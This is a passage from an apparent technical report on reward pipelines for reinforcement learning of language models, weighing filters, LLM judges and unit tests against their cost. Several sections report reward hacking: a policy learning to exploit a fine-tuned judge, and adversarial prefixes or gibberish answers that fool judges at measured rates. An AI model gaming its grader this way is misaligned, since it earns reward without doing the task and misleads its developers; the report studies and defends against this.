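When both policies are trained for the same number of updates, the one trained with the filter learns from twice as many useful groups, but it also uses twice as many rollouts. At equal rollouts, both policies learn from the same number of useful groups, and the filter only combines them into fewer, less noisy updates. The filtered policy can therefore do better than the unfiltered one at equal updates but worse at equal rollouts.

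An unfiltered run with batches of 1,024 groups would match the filtered run on updates, rollouts and useful groups. Besides the scale of the updates, the only difference would be that the filter keeps the number of useful groups constant as the share of uniform groups changes. If the unfiltered run does equally well, the developer doesn't need the filter.

A third comparison is computing time. Yu and colleagues argue that the extra sampling need not slow training, because a few very long responses often determine how long generation takes. Their policy reached the same performance faster with dynamic sampling. In other setups, the extra sampling took substantial time. *LSPO* (2025), which selects data by response length, tested a filter whose threshold let the number of retained responses vary. This filter had to resample repeatedly in some steps, so it completed fewer updates in the same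 budget and produced a worse policy than the standard LSPO filter, which keeps a fixed share.

Dynamic sampling also inherits the reward pipeline's errors. Early in the run that Xu and colleagues examined, about 30% of the groups that received no reward contained a correct answer. Dropping these groups for one step does no extra harm, but permanently removing their prompts would.

The filter can also make the opposite error and keep groups it should remove. If all eight rollouts are correct and the pipeline's recall is 93%, as it is for the checker and judge in the running example, random errors make the rewards differ in 44% of these groups. The filter keeps those groups, and their only effect is to push the policy away from correct responses.

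### The DAPO ablation

Yu and colleagues added five techniques to GRPO one after another while training Qwen2.5-32B. Two are filters: dynamic sampling and overlong filtering, which excludes responses that exceed the length limit from the update. The scores are average accuracy on AIME 2024:

| Technique added | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 30 | |
| Overlong filtering | 36 | +6 |
| Clip-higher, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 | +2 |
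| A gradual penalty for very long responses | 41 | +3 |
| Token-level loss, which weights tokens equally instead of responses | 42 | +1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 |

The gains can't be used to rank the techniques, because each gain depends on which techniques had already been added. Overlong filtering was added first, so its 6 points are the gain over the base. Dynamic sampling was added last, so its 8 points are what the full pipeline would lose without it. A technique's gain when added to the base can differ greatly from the loss when it is removed from the full pipeline, as with the redundant and complementary layers in the previous section.

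The table covers only one of the 120 orders in which the five techniques can be added, and a different order could change the measured gains. Overlong filtering and the length penalty both change how training treats long responses, so whichever came second might add less. Clip-higher keeps responses varied, which affects how many groups have uniform rewards and thus how much dynamic sampling can help.

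The table also doesn't report the variation between runs. A 1-point gain on AIME 2024 is less than a third of a problem, while the 8-point gain for dynamic sampling is between two and three.

### Testing the filters one at a time

Later studies found that the benefit of overlong filtering depends on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages with increasing limits, and compared runs with and without the filter from the same starting model at each stage. The filter clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses were initially too long. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the policy trained without it scored higher:

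| Benchmark | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 45.1 | 48.0 |

The 1.2-point difference on AIME 2024 is weak evidence. Sampling noise in the evaluation has a standard deviation of 0.7 points per score, or about 1.0 for the difference between two scores, and variation between training runs adds to that. However, training without the filter gave higher scores on all four benchmarks.

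*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B models, with the filter helping substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens but little at 20,000. To explain this, the paper examined the truncated responses. More of them were repetitive or never ended at the 20,000-token limit, while more were cut off during productive reasoning at 8,000.

The filter's precision therefore changes with the token limit. If its purpose is to protect sound reasoning from an undeserved penalty, most of its removals may be justified at 8,000 tokens. At 32,000, it also removes rambling responses that deserve the penalty. AceReason-Nemotron likewise attributes its last result to the penalty, which trained the policy to finish within the limit.

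It also matters whether training excludes a response before or after calculating the advantages. Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct, three are wrong and two are truncated. If training counts the truncated rollouts as wrong when it calculates the advantages, then leaves them out of the update, the correct rollouts get +1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77. If it removes the truncated rollouts first, the values are +1 and −1. An ablation should say which version it tested.

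There is less independent evidence on dynamic sampling. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) compared DAPO with and without it, using groups of eight responses. Dynamic sampling did not improve accuracy and added more than 25% to the computing time per step. The paper suggests that the filter may remove the correct responses to a prompt and leave only worse ones. But DAPO's own filter keeps or drops the whole group, so this result may reflect a different implementation.

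*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* also combined token-level loss with a different way of normalizing advantages. This simpler method, which included neither filter, outperformed full DAPO on two Qwen3 base models. The filters are therefore not always necessary, but the two methods differed in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't measure what the filters contributed.

### Repairing tasks instead of removing them

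A filter with low precision can still help reviewers decide which tasks to check. In the example, reviewing the 2,150 flagged tasks takes about a fifth of the work of reviewing all 10,000. If reviewers repair the 800 broken ones and return the 1,350 sound ones, the developer keeps every task and only 2% are still broken.

To avoid the parsing errors of rule-based checkers, Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite questions so that the answer became an integer. For example, a question whose answer was (a + √b)/c would instead ask for a + b + c.

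Repair may be the only effective remedy for wrong reference answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) built training sets with wrong labels taken from a model's own mistakes and tested several algorithms meant to improve training. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and by 9.8 points with 100%. Correcting the gradient failed even when the correction used the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels helped.

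Repairs are most efficient when they target the worst tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhang used 16 sampled programs per task to predict where weak unit tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of these false positives. They also cite a study that used the policy's majority answer as the label. Correcting the labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose the same number at random as a size-matched control.

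Removing data is still useful when repairing it would take too long or might introduce new errors, as many of the model-written unit tests described earlier did. Beam's developers removed tasks when new ways of cheating appeared during training, and accepted a smaller pool.

### Weighting votes instead of filtering them

A filter must either keep or remove each item, even when the evidence is weak. Giving doubtful items less weight uses the same evidence without discarding them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for training without reference answers. In the basic method, the policy answers each question 64 times, and rollouts that match the most common answer earn reward. This reinforces mistakes if that answer is wrong.

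Liao and colleagues added a small language model that turns each response's calculations into a program, runs it and compares the result with the response's answer. A response that passes gets several votes, and every other response gets one. Giving passing responses infinite weight would make the check a hard filter, because only those responses would affect the outcome.

Two invented questions show why a moderate weight can work better:

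| Question and answer | Responses | Approved | Votes at weight 5 | Votes with a hard filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, correct answer | 10 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| First, most common wrong answer | 14 | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| Second, correct answer | 20 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| Second, most common wrong answer | 8 | 2 | 16 | 2 |

On the first question, both methods correct the majority's mistake. On the second, the majority is right, but the verifier approves only one of the 20 correct responses. The hard filter then selects the wrong answer, while the weighted vote still selects the right one.

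The real verifier was weak. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 25% to 39%, so most of the responses it approved were wrong. Approval can still be informative because correct responses are rare on hard questions. If the first question's other 40 responses were all wrong and the verifier approved 10 of them, its precision would be 29%, but it would have approved half of the correct responses and only 22% of the wrong ones.

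Weighted voting beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks, by 0.6 to 5.0 points. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8% with a weight of 5. A weight of 2 came within 0.4 points of that result, but hard filtering lowered performance. Liao and colleagues took some baseline scores from the earlier paper on majority voting instead of rerunning those baselines, so differences in setup may account for part of the gains.

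Weighting still requires an informative verifier. With a half-billion-parameter verifier that could barely write code, the chosen answers became less stable than under plain majority voting. The experiment weighted only the votes that chose the label, and every sampled response could still be used for training. A developer could similarly sample suspicious tasks less often instead of deleting them. In the example, sampling the 2,150 flagged tasks at half the normal rate would leave 6.7% of the training data broken, compared with 2.5% after deletion. It would also preserve half of the training on the sound tasks that the filter flagged by mistake.

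## What have controlled comparisons found when a layer is added or removed?

A few published studies have changed one reward layer, kept the rest of the training fixed and compared the resulting policies. In two of them, adding a language-model judge after a rule-based checker raised average math accuracy by 2 to 3 points, but much of that gain depends on which benchmarks are averaged and which grader scores them. Replacing weak unit tests with much stronger ones made almost no difference to accuracy.

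### A judge behind a rule-based checker

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a large set of math problems, with and without a judge that reviewed answers the checker rejected. The checker was the Math-Verify library, and the judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Each training step used 1,024 problems with eight rollouts per problem.

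The judge had less to correct than the headline figures suggest. The average recall of 86% that Huang and colleagues give for rule-based checkers matches the mean of only one of the three they tested. Math-Verify, the one they trained with, averaged 93%. The next table shows what the judge added on four sets of problems:

| Problems | Recall, checker | Recall, checker and judge | Precision, checker | Precision, checker and judge |
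|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.1% | 97.6% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| DeepScaleR | 93.5% | 96.8% | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| ORZ-Math | 95.3% | 97.9% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 87.7% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 95.4% |

On DeepScaleR, these figures imply that J rose from about 0.93 to 0.95. On Skywork-OR1, J probably fell, because only 52% of the answers that the judge newly accepted were correct, and more than roughly 64% had to be correct for J to rise. That threshold is the share of correct answers among all the responses. The estimate of 64% relies on the study's random-guessing baseline, which had a precision of 18% on the answers the checker rejected, so about 18% of those rejected answers were correct.

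The responses in this static test came from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, not from the policy. Rule-based checkers rejected fewer correct answers from weaker models, so the judge may have had even less to correct during training.

Even so, the policy trained with the judge scored higher on all six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Checker | Checker and judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.8 | 93.3 | +0.5 |
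| MATH-500 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Minerva Math | 37.5 | 41.2 | +3.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 42.2 | 42.5 | +0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.3 | 20.4 | +5.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 62.3 | 64.1 | +1.8 |
| Average | 55.0 | 57.3 | +2.3 |

An early version of the paper reported an average gain of more than 3 points. The difference from the latest version comes entirely from AMC 2023, a benchmark of 40 problems. The early version scored one answer per problem and found a gain of 7.5 points there. The latest version averages the scores of 32 answers per problem, which reduces the gain to 1.8 points.

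The measured gain also depends on the grader. Rule-based checkers similar to Math-Verify usually grade such benchmarks, and they can reject correct answers in evaluation just as they do in training. The early version therefore also reported scores with GPT-4o as the grader. On Minerva Math, switching to GPT-4o raised the score of the policy trained with the checker alone from 37.5 to 53.3 and that of the policy trained with the judge from 41.2 to 50.0, so the judge's 3.7-point lead became a 3.3-point deficit. If the later, more stable AMC scores replace the early ones, the average gain from the judge under GPT-4o's grading is about 1 point instead of 2.3.

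Each score comes from the best checkpoint of what appears to be a single run. If these average scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 0.7 points. A gain of 1 point could then plausibly be due to chance, but a gain of 2.3 points would be hard to explain that way.

The gain is also larger than the theory for random errors predicts. Under that theory, the rise in J on DeepScaleR should make initial learning only about 2% faster. But the policy trained with the judge improved by 16.3 points over the untrained model, compared with 14.0 for the checker alone, a 16% larger gain. One possible explanation is that the false negatives cluster on certain problems, which the judge makes learnable. Luck in a single pair of runs could also account for part of the difference.

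Huang and colleagues report that the judge added 25.7% to training time. They also report that training longer with the checker alone didn't close the gap, so spending the extra time on more checker-only steps would not have worked as well.

Controlled comparisons found that adding a judge helped more where the rule-based checker missed more correct answers. On WebInstruct-Verified, a set of general science questions, Math-Verify accepted only 47% of correct answers, and a pipeline with a judge beat the rules alone by 3.6 points. The checker missed eight times as large a share of correct answers there as on DeepScaleR, but the gain was only about one and a half times as large. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge's benefit grows in proportion to the share of correct answers the checker misses.

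### A cheaper judge on problems that are hard to check

Xu and colleagues tested the same arrangement with TinyV. It has 1.5 billion parameters, like the judge in the previous comparison, but it answers only "True" or "False" without written reasoning. They fine-tuned it on 159,000 graded answers, half of them correct, using labels from two larger language models. Then they trained two Qwen models on 5,000 problems, either with a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier alone or with TinyV reviewing its rejections. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, from adding TinyV:

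| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | +10.0 | +6.4 |
| MATH-500 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| AMC 2023 and 2024 | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| OlympiadBench | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Average | +2.6 | +2.8 |

Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built for the study. Each of its 250 problems had caused Prime Verifier to reject at least one correct answer. Without this benchmark, the average gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. The 4.8 points on AMC amount to four problems out of 83, with one attempt per problem.

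The training data also favored TinyV. All 5,000 problems had already produced false negatives, so the judge had far more to correct than it would on an ordinary set. During training with the checker alone, about 20% of rollouts were correct answers that the checker rejected. By the end of training, roughly half the problems had produced at least one such rollout. Using these problems is a reasonable way to test whether a judge can help at all, but it probably overstates the average benefit.

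On the other hand, the evaluation may have understated TinyV's benefit. Prime Verifier graded the three standard benchmarks, so correct answers in forms it can't match counted as wrong. A language model graded HardVerify-Math. Half of its problems come from OlympiadBench and MATH, where the measured gains were small or negative, so the different grader may explain part of the difference in gains, along with the selection of difficult answers. Regrading all four benchmarks with one independent grader would separate the two effects.

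TinyV added 6% to training time, about a quarter of the overhead that Huang and colleagues measured with a judge of the same size. Much of the difference probably arises because TinyV gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, although the two studies also used different hardware and settings. Xu and colleagues also trained a version of TinyV that writes an analysis before its verdict. Policies trained with the two versions performed about equally well, but training took 53.7 hours with the written analysis and 18.7 hours without it.

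Developers sometimes avoid false negatives by training only on questions with simple answers. To test this approach, Xu and colleagues trained another pair of policies on 5,000 DeepScaleR problems whose answers are easy to check. On HardVerify-Math, these policies scored 5.6 and 6.8 points below the policies trained on hard-to-check problems with Prime Verifier alone. For hard-to-check questions, tolerating the false negatives worked better than avoiding the problems that caused them. However, the two training sets also differ in other ways, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between graders.

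The study also offers a mathematical argument that false negatives slow learning. It shows that the policy moves further in one update when rewards are accurate than when they contain false negatives. This supports a claim about speed, but a policy that moves further in each step doesn't necessarily end with higher accuracy, so the evidence for a better final policy comes from the benchmarks.

Cai and colleagues, by contrast, found that sending a random sample of rejections to TinyV lowered accuracy for three of four models. Sampling may be one reason, because the same answer can earn reward in one rollout and not in another if TinyV reviews only some of the rejections. Another possible reason is that the training problems produced fewer false negatives for TinyV to correct. TinyV was also trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so it may accept answers too readily when most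 of those it reviews are wrong.

### Does a more accurate judge give a better reward?

Huang and colleagues placed several judges behind the same checker, so readers can compare a judge's accuracy with the result of training. In the next table, each judge's precision and recall are averages over the checker's rejections on the four sets of problems. The pipeline's recall is for DeepScaleR, the training set.

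| Judge | Judge's precision | Judge's recall | Pipeline's recall | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 93.5% | 55.0 |
| Original 1.5B model | 68% | 49% | 96.8% | 57.3 |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 97.3% | 55.6 |
| general-verifier | 90% | 86% | 98.7% | 57.0 |

The general-verifier is another 1.5-billion-parameter model that a different group trained to check answers in many subjects. It was by far the most accurate of the three judges, but the policy trained with it scored 0.3 points lower than the policy trained with the least accurate judge.

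This is weaker evidence against accurate judges than it seems. The checker settles most cases before a judge sees them, so large differences between judges become small differences between pipelines. The judges' recall on the answers the checker rejected ranged from 49% to 86%, but the whole pipeline's recall ranged only from 96.8% to 98.7%. The effect of such a small difference can't be reliably detected from one run with each judge. The comparison would be more informative on WebInstruct-Verified, where the checker leaves about half of the correct answers for the judge.

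The static figures are also imprecise. On DeepScaleR, the random guesser had a recall of 30% instead of the expected 50%, which suggests that the test set contained few correct answers that the checker had rejected. If so, judging a few answers differently could change a judge's recall by several points.

The fine-tuned judge is the clearest example of accuracy failing to predict the result of training. The policy learned to exploit it after about 450 steps. Huang and colleagues had trained the judge on about 20,000 correct verdicts on ordinary model responses to 1,000 problems. A judge trained on such data can learn to grade honest attempts well without learning to reject text that is not an attempt.

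Fine-tuning may not be the only cause of the failure, because the judges' prompts also differed. The fine-tuned judge's prompt included the original question, while the untuned models' prompt gave only the two answers to compare. The untuned models' prompt also included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings, which the fine-tuned judge's prompt lacked. Running the fine-tuned and untuned judges on the same prompt would show how much of the failure came from fine-tuning.

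### Probing a judge with nonsense

Huang and colleagues looked for such weaknesses directly by writing 13 types of deceptive or meaningless answers, pairing them with about 471 problems, and measuring how often each judge accepted them. The table shows four of these types. An adversarial prefix is a statement such as a claim to know that the answer is correct.

| Judge | Gibberish | Empty symbols | Adversarial prefix | Explanation claiming correctness |
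|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B model | 20.8% | 23.6% | 21.7% | 25.5% |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 10.6% | 29.5% | 35.0% | 27.6% |
| general-verifier | 18.1% | 5.9% | 22.1% | 28.5% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The xVerify models, which were trained to check answers and give a verdict without written reasoning, accepted almost none of the deceptive answers. The smaller xVerify model accepted none of the answers with an adversarial prefix, while the fine-tuned judge accepted 35%. Accuracy on honest answers doesn't explain this difference, because both models had a recall of 62% on the checker's rejections and the smaller xVerify model's precision was only 6 points higher.

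Huang and colleagues found no sign of exploitation when they used xVerify-3B to supply the reward. The policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024 by the end of training, compared with 20.4% for the best checkpoint with the original judge. This suggests that robustness did not reduce accuracy, though the difference is too small to show that xVerify was the better source of reward.

The probe was less useful for distinguishing between vulnerable judges. The original model accepted gibberish about twice as often as its fine-tuned version, but only the run with the fine-tuned version failed. A policy must also encounter a weakness before it can exploit it. A high acceptance rate is therefore a reason to change the judge or watch the run closely, but it doesn't mean the run will collapse.

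How long the policy has to find a weakness also matters. By step 450, the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge had produced about 3.7 million rollouts. A full TinyV run, with smaller batches, produced about 480,000, so the better results with TinyV come from runs with about an eighth as many chances to find an exploit.

### Stronger unit tests in place of weak ones

The judges in these experiments were meant to correct false negatives. With unit tests, the main concern is false positives, and the best evidence on those comes from Zhang. The study responds to an audit of two public coding benchmarks, which found that 25% to 28.5% of tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The audit called for an experiment comparing training on repaired and unrepaired tasks with the same compute.

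Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on MBPP problems using either the original tests (about three per problem) or a generated set (about 105 per problem). The policy earned 8.37 points more training reward with the original tests, but the larger set improved accuracy on held-out problems by just the 0.20 points mentioned earlier, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Most of the extra reward therefore corresponded to no measurable gain or loss in ability.

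The 8.37-point gap probably overstates how much undeserved reward the original tests gave. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger set and could confirm that 47.6% were wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. The other failures usually came from a faulty generated test, an input the task didn't allow, a different output convention, or a time limit. If the same share applied to the gap, wrong programs would account for about 4 of the 8.37 points.

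Establishing that share took several attempts. A first blind check covered 24 programs, and in eight cases the verdict depended on the test suites rather than the program. A second check also failed. Zhang then reviewed every program under written rules, and as the rules improved, the share of confirmed errors fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6%. Treating the larger test set as an oracle would have about doubled the count of wrong programs.

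### Why did the false positives do so little harm?

False positives from a fixed test suite are systematic, since the same wrong program passes every time. Such errors can ruin training, but they did not here. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set hardly changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. It did not grow in a later preregistered run of 800 steps either.

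The trained policies seem to have kept making mistakes that the untrained models already made, rather than learning to exploit the tests. Zhang sampled new programs from the untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. For nine of the eleven most persistent errors, these programs gave the same wrong output at least as often as the trained policies' accepted programs did. On the task with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, whereas a policy that had learned one rewarded trick would be expected to repeat it.

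GRPO compares programs within a group, which helps to explain this. A wrong program that passes gets the same advantage as a correct program in its group, so training doesn't favour either one. The harmful groups are those in which every accepted program is wrong, and they made up 12% to 14% of the groups with any accepted program, depending on the model. Training on these groups did push the policy towards wrong programs, but the programs varied enough that no single pattern became dominant.

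A policy could still become more confident in its mistakes even if its sampled programs didn't show it. Zhang checked for this in two of the three models by comparing the probabilities that the trained policies assigned to false positives and to correct programs of similar length. The policies showed no clear preference for the false positives, though the method could have missed a very small one.

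A more basic limitation is that the policies learned little with either set of tests. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, another set of programming problems. The upper limit for the harm from the original tests was 0.75 points, which is small but about a third of the total gain. Bad rewards could do more harm in a setting where training improves the policy by 20 points.

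Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, using five seeds for each. The loss from the original tests stayed within the preregistered margin of 1.5 points for all three models. However, the models are all small and the runs were short, at 400 steps. Larger models might find errors that these could not, and Zhang makes no claim about them.

### Predicting where the tests will fail

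Before training, Zhang also tested a way to find the problems on which the original tests would reward wrong programs. The method has three steps:

1. Sample 16 programs for each problem from the untrained model.
2. Run every program against both sets of tests.
3. Divide the number of programs that pass the original tests but fail the larger set by the number that pass the original tests.

This gives each problem a leakiness score. For example, if eight programs pass the original tests and two of them fail the larger set, the score is 0.25.

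The score predicted well how problems would rank by the share of false positives among their rewarded programs during training. The rank correlation was 0.80 for Qwen, 0.81 for deepseek-coder and 0.70 for Llama, where 1 would mean the same order. Adjusting for difficulty lowered Qwen's correlation only to 0.79, so the audit did more than pick out hard problems. On the 77 training problems with a score above zero, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

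The audit is least reliable for problems that the untrained model rarely solves. Each model had one problem that scored zero in the audit, but more than half of the rewarded programs for that problem later proved to be false positives. At most four of the 16 sampled programs had passed the original tests on these problems. If four programs pass and none is a false positive, the true share of false positives could still be as high as 60%. More samples would help, and a developer can treat a zero based on only a few passing programs as missing information instead of a clean result.

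The score also shows only where false rewards will occur, not how much damage they will do. In this experiment, the audit located the errors accurately, but the average damage was too small to measure.

### A reward model multiplied by a verifier

In the drawer task from *CriticHack*, the policies succeeded in 108 of 128 trials with the verifier alone and in the same number with the reward model added. If the trials are independent, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 9 percentage points in either direction, and variation between training runs would widen it. The experiment rules out a large improvement in this task, but the reward model could still have raised or lowered the success rate by several points.

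### The comparisons side by side

The table puts the main comparisons together. Only Zhang has enough runs for an interval that covers variation between seeds.

| Change to the reward | Static change | Change in the trained policy | Runs per arm | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge reviews rejections (Huang and colleagues) | Recall 93.5% to 96.8%, precision 99.5% to 98.6% | +2.3 points, or about +1 with GPT-4o as grader | Apparently 1 | 25.7% more training time |
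| Fine-tuned version of the same judge (Huang and colleagues) | Recall 93.5% to 97.3%, precision 99.5% to 98.3% | +0.6 points at best, then collapse | Apparently 1 | A judge of the same size |
| TinyV reviews rejections (Xu and colleagues) | Reviews a checker that wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts | +2.6 and +2.8 points, or +0.2 and +1.6 without HardVerify-Math | Apparently 1 | 6% more training time |
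| Larger test set replaces the original (Zhang) | Training reward 8.37 points lower | +0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74) | 5 | About 105 tests per problem instead of 3 |
| Reward model multiplied by a verifier (*CriticHack*) | Graded score instead of the verifier's alone | None visible: 108 of 128 successes in both arms | 2 | One more model to run |

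## How should one decide whether to keep a layer?

The published gains are small and depend on the rest of the pipeline, so developers usually have to measure a layer in their own pipeline. Regrading stored rollouts takes far less compute than training and is often enough to rule a layer out, so it makes sense to start with the measurement that needs the least compute and stop once a result settles the decision.

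| Step | What it takes | Result that settles the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the layer on stored rollouts that reach it | Compute for a few thousand verdicts | It changes almost no verdicts: remove it |
| 2. Label the changed verdicts and compute the change in J | Tens to hundreds of labels | The whole interval is below zero: remove it |
| 3. Look for systematic false positives | Reading the mistakes and submitting nonsense answers | The policy could learn to trigger one: repair the layer and return to step 1, or remove it |
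| 4. Run a short ablation with an independent grader | A few short training runs | The policy exploits the layer or clearly gets worse: remove it |
| 5. Run a full ablation | Several full runs per arm | The interval is entirely above or below the gain that would justify the cost |

The number of changed verdicts limits what a layer can achieve. If a judge accepts 2 more of 1,000 rollouts and 400 of the 1,000 are correct, recall can't rise by more than half a percentage point. Such a small change matters only if the newly accepted rollouts come from prompts that would otherwise get no reward.

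Step 2 can need very few labels. In the running example, 28 of the judge's 41 new acceptances are correct, or 68%, with a 95% interval of 53% to 80%. J rises if this share exceeds the policy's success rate of 40%. The whole interval is above 40%, so 41 labels are enough to show that J rises. If only 9 of the 41 had been correct, the interval would have been 12% to 37%, and the developer could have stopped at this step.

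Step 3 is still necessary when J rises, because Egashira and colleagues found that a checker with a lower initial false-positive rate can still train a worse policy. Sometimes the developer can repair the weakness. In an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu that Gupta and Joshi describe, fine-tuning a judge on text known to fool it cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. But new searches found other text that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time, so a repaired judge needs new probes as well as the old ones.

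A short ablation can reveal a large loss or an early exploit, but it can't show that a layer is safe, because some exploits appear only after hundreds of steps.

A full ablation may cost more than the layer. With four runs per arm and a judge that adds 6% to the cost of training, the ablation costs as much as 8.2 ordinary runs. Removing the judge would save that much only after about 137 further runs, or about 35 if the judge adds 25.7%. The full ablation is worthwhile mainly when a plausible difference in accuracy matters more than the overhead. If the decision is still open after step 4 and the developer can't justify step 5, leaving the layer out is a reasonable default, because it is certain to add overhead but may not help.

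### What does a layer cost?

*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), which uses a verifier to choose among a coding agent's possible actions, expresses the cost of scoring as a fraction of the cost of the agent's output. A similar ratio works for training. If s is the share of rollouts that reach the layer, and β is the cost of one verdict divided by the cost of generating and training on one rollout, the layer increases the cost of a step by

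$$\text{overhead}=s\,\beta$$

Suppose β is 9% for the judge in the running example. The checker rejects 65.3% of rollouts at first, so the judge adds 5.9% overhead to a step. When the policy's success rate reaches 80%, the checker rejects only 31%, and the overhead falls to 2.8%.

*DUET* (2026) points out that the total number of tokens increasingly dominates the cost of a training run. Even a small judge can therefore be expensive if it writes long explanations. A judge's effect on training time also depends on scheduling. It may add little delay if it grades finished rollouts while the policy is still generating others, but if the update has to wait for the last verdict, a few slow ones can delay the whole step.

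Keeping the judge also adds work and risk beyond the compute bill. Audits need more labels because the judge makes its own kind of mistake. Changing the checker, the judge's prompt or the judge model can make earlier measurements obsolete. The developer also has to record more versions and settings to make a run reproducible. The judge gives the policy another set of errors to learn to exploit, and the expected damage is the probability of an exploit times the damage it would do.

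### What else could the same budget buy?

The simplest alternative to keeping a layer is to train longer without it. Under the theory for random errors, the policy goes from 40% to 80% correct in about 7% fewer steps with the judge. A judge that adds 6% to the cost of each step cancels nearly all of that saving, and one that adds 25.7% makes the run about 17% more expensive.

A developer can also get more training signal from the same number of rollouts. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) proposes abandoning a prompt after a few rollouts if its rewards will probably all be equal, and spending the remaining rollouts on new prompts. Suppose that for half of the prompts, the policy either always succeeds or always fails, and that it solves each of the others half the time. Getting one group with a gradient takes about 16 rollouts if every prompt gets eight, but about 13 if the developer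 abandons each prompt whose first four rewards are equal. However, prompts whose correct answers the checker can't parse also look unsolvable, so this method would abandon them too.

Repairing tests or labels is often a better use of money than adding a layer, because the developer pays for a repair once but pays for a layer in every run. Repair works best when a few tasks cause a large share of the errors, as they did in the unit tests Zhang studied. It can also be cheap. Gupta and Joshi report that the automated process in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60.

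### A decision for the running example

Suppose a full run with the checker alone costs $20,000 and raises the policy's accuracy from 40% to 80%. The table shows how adding the judge would change the cost of reaching the same accuracy, if both the judge's and the checker's errors are random and evenly spread. The labelling and upkeep costs are assumptions.

| Item | Change in cost per run |
|---|---|
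| 7% fewer training steps | −$1,400 |
| Compute for the judge, about 4% on average | +$800 |
| 200 extra audit labels at $3 each | +$600 |
| Upkeep and record-keeping | +$500 |
| Total | +$500 |

On these figures the judge doesn't quite pay for itself, but a gain of a full point in accuracy would be worth more than $500 to the developer. The developer therefore runs an ablation with four runs per arm, each a quarter of the full length, for about $40,000. Both arms get the same total budget, so the arm without the judge trains for more steps. The policy trained with the judge scores 0.2 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.1 if the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points.

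The judge may still be useful, since this interval includes a gain of one point. But detecting a difference of half a point would take 16 full runs per arm, or about $640,000. The developer should remove the judge because it has no demonstrated gain, a small net cost and a continuing risk of exploitation.

### If the false negatives fall on hard prompts

The same average difference can hide a useful layer. Suppose the checker cannot parse the answers to 10% of the test problems, all of them hard. The policy trained with the judge scores 6.5 points higher on these, with an interval from 2 to 11, and 0.5 points lower on the rest. The average difference over all the problems is still 0.2 points. If the developer chose this breakdown before seeing the results, it is good evidence that the policy learns something from the judge that it can't learn from the checker.

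The best response may still not be to keep the judge as it is. In the version of the running example where all 56 false negatives fall on 14 prompts, those prompts produce 112 rollouts, half of them correct. The developer has several options:

| Reward | Reviews per 1,000 rollouts | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 0 | 0.855 | 99.1% |
| Judge reviews all rejections | 653 | 0.903 | 95.9% |
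| Judge reviews only the 14 prompts | 112 | 0.923 | 98.9% |
| Checker repaired to parse these answers | 0 | 0.995 | 99.3% |

Repairing the checker is best if a few new rules can cover the answers. If the answers vary too much for that, the developer should keep the judge for these prompts only. This retains all 28 correct answers that the judge recovers, avoids about 12 of its 13 mistakes and cuts reviews by 83%.

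### When should the judge come out?

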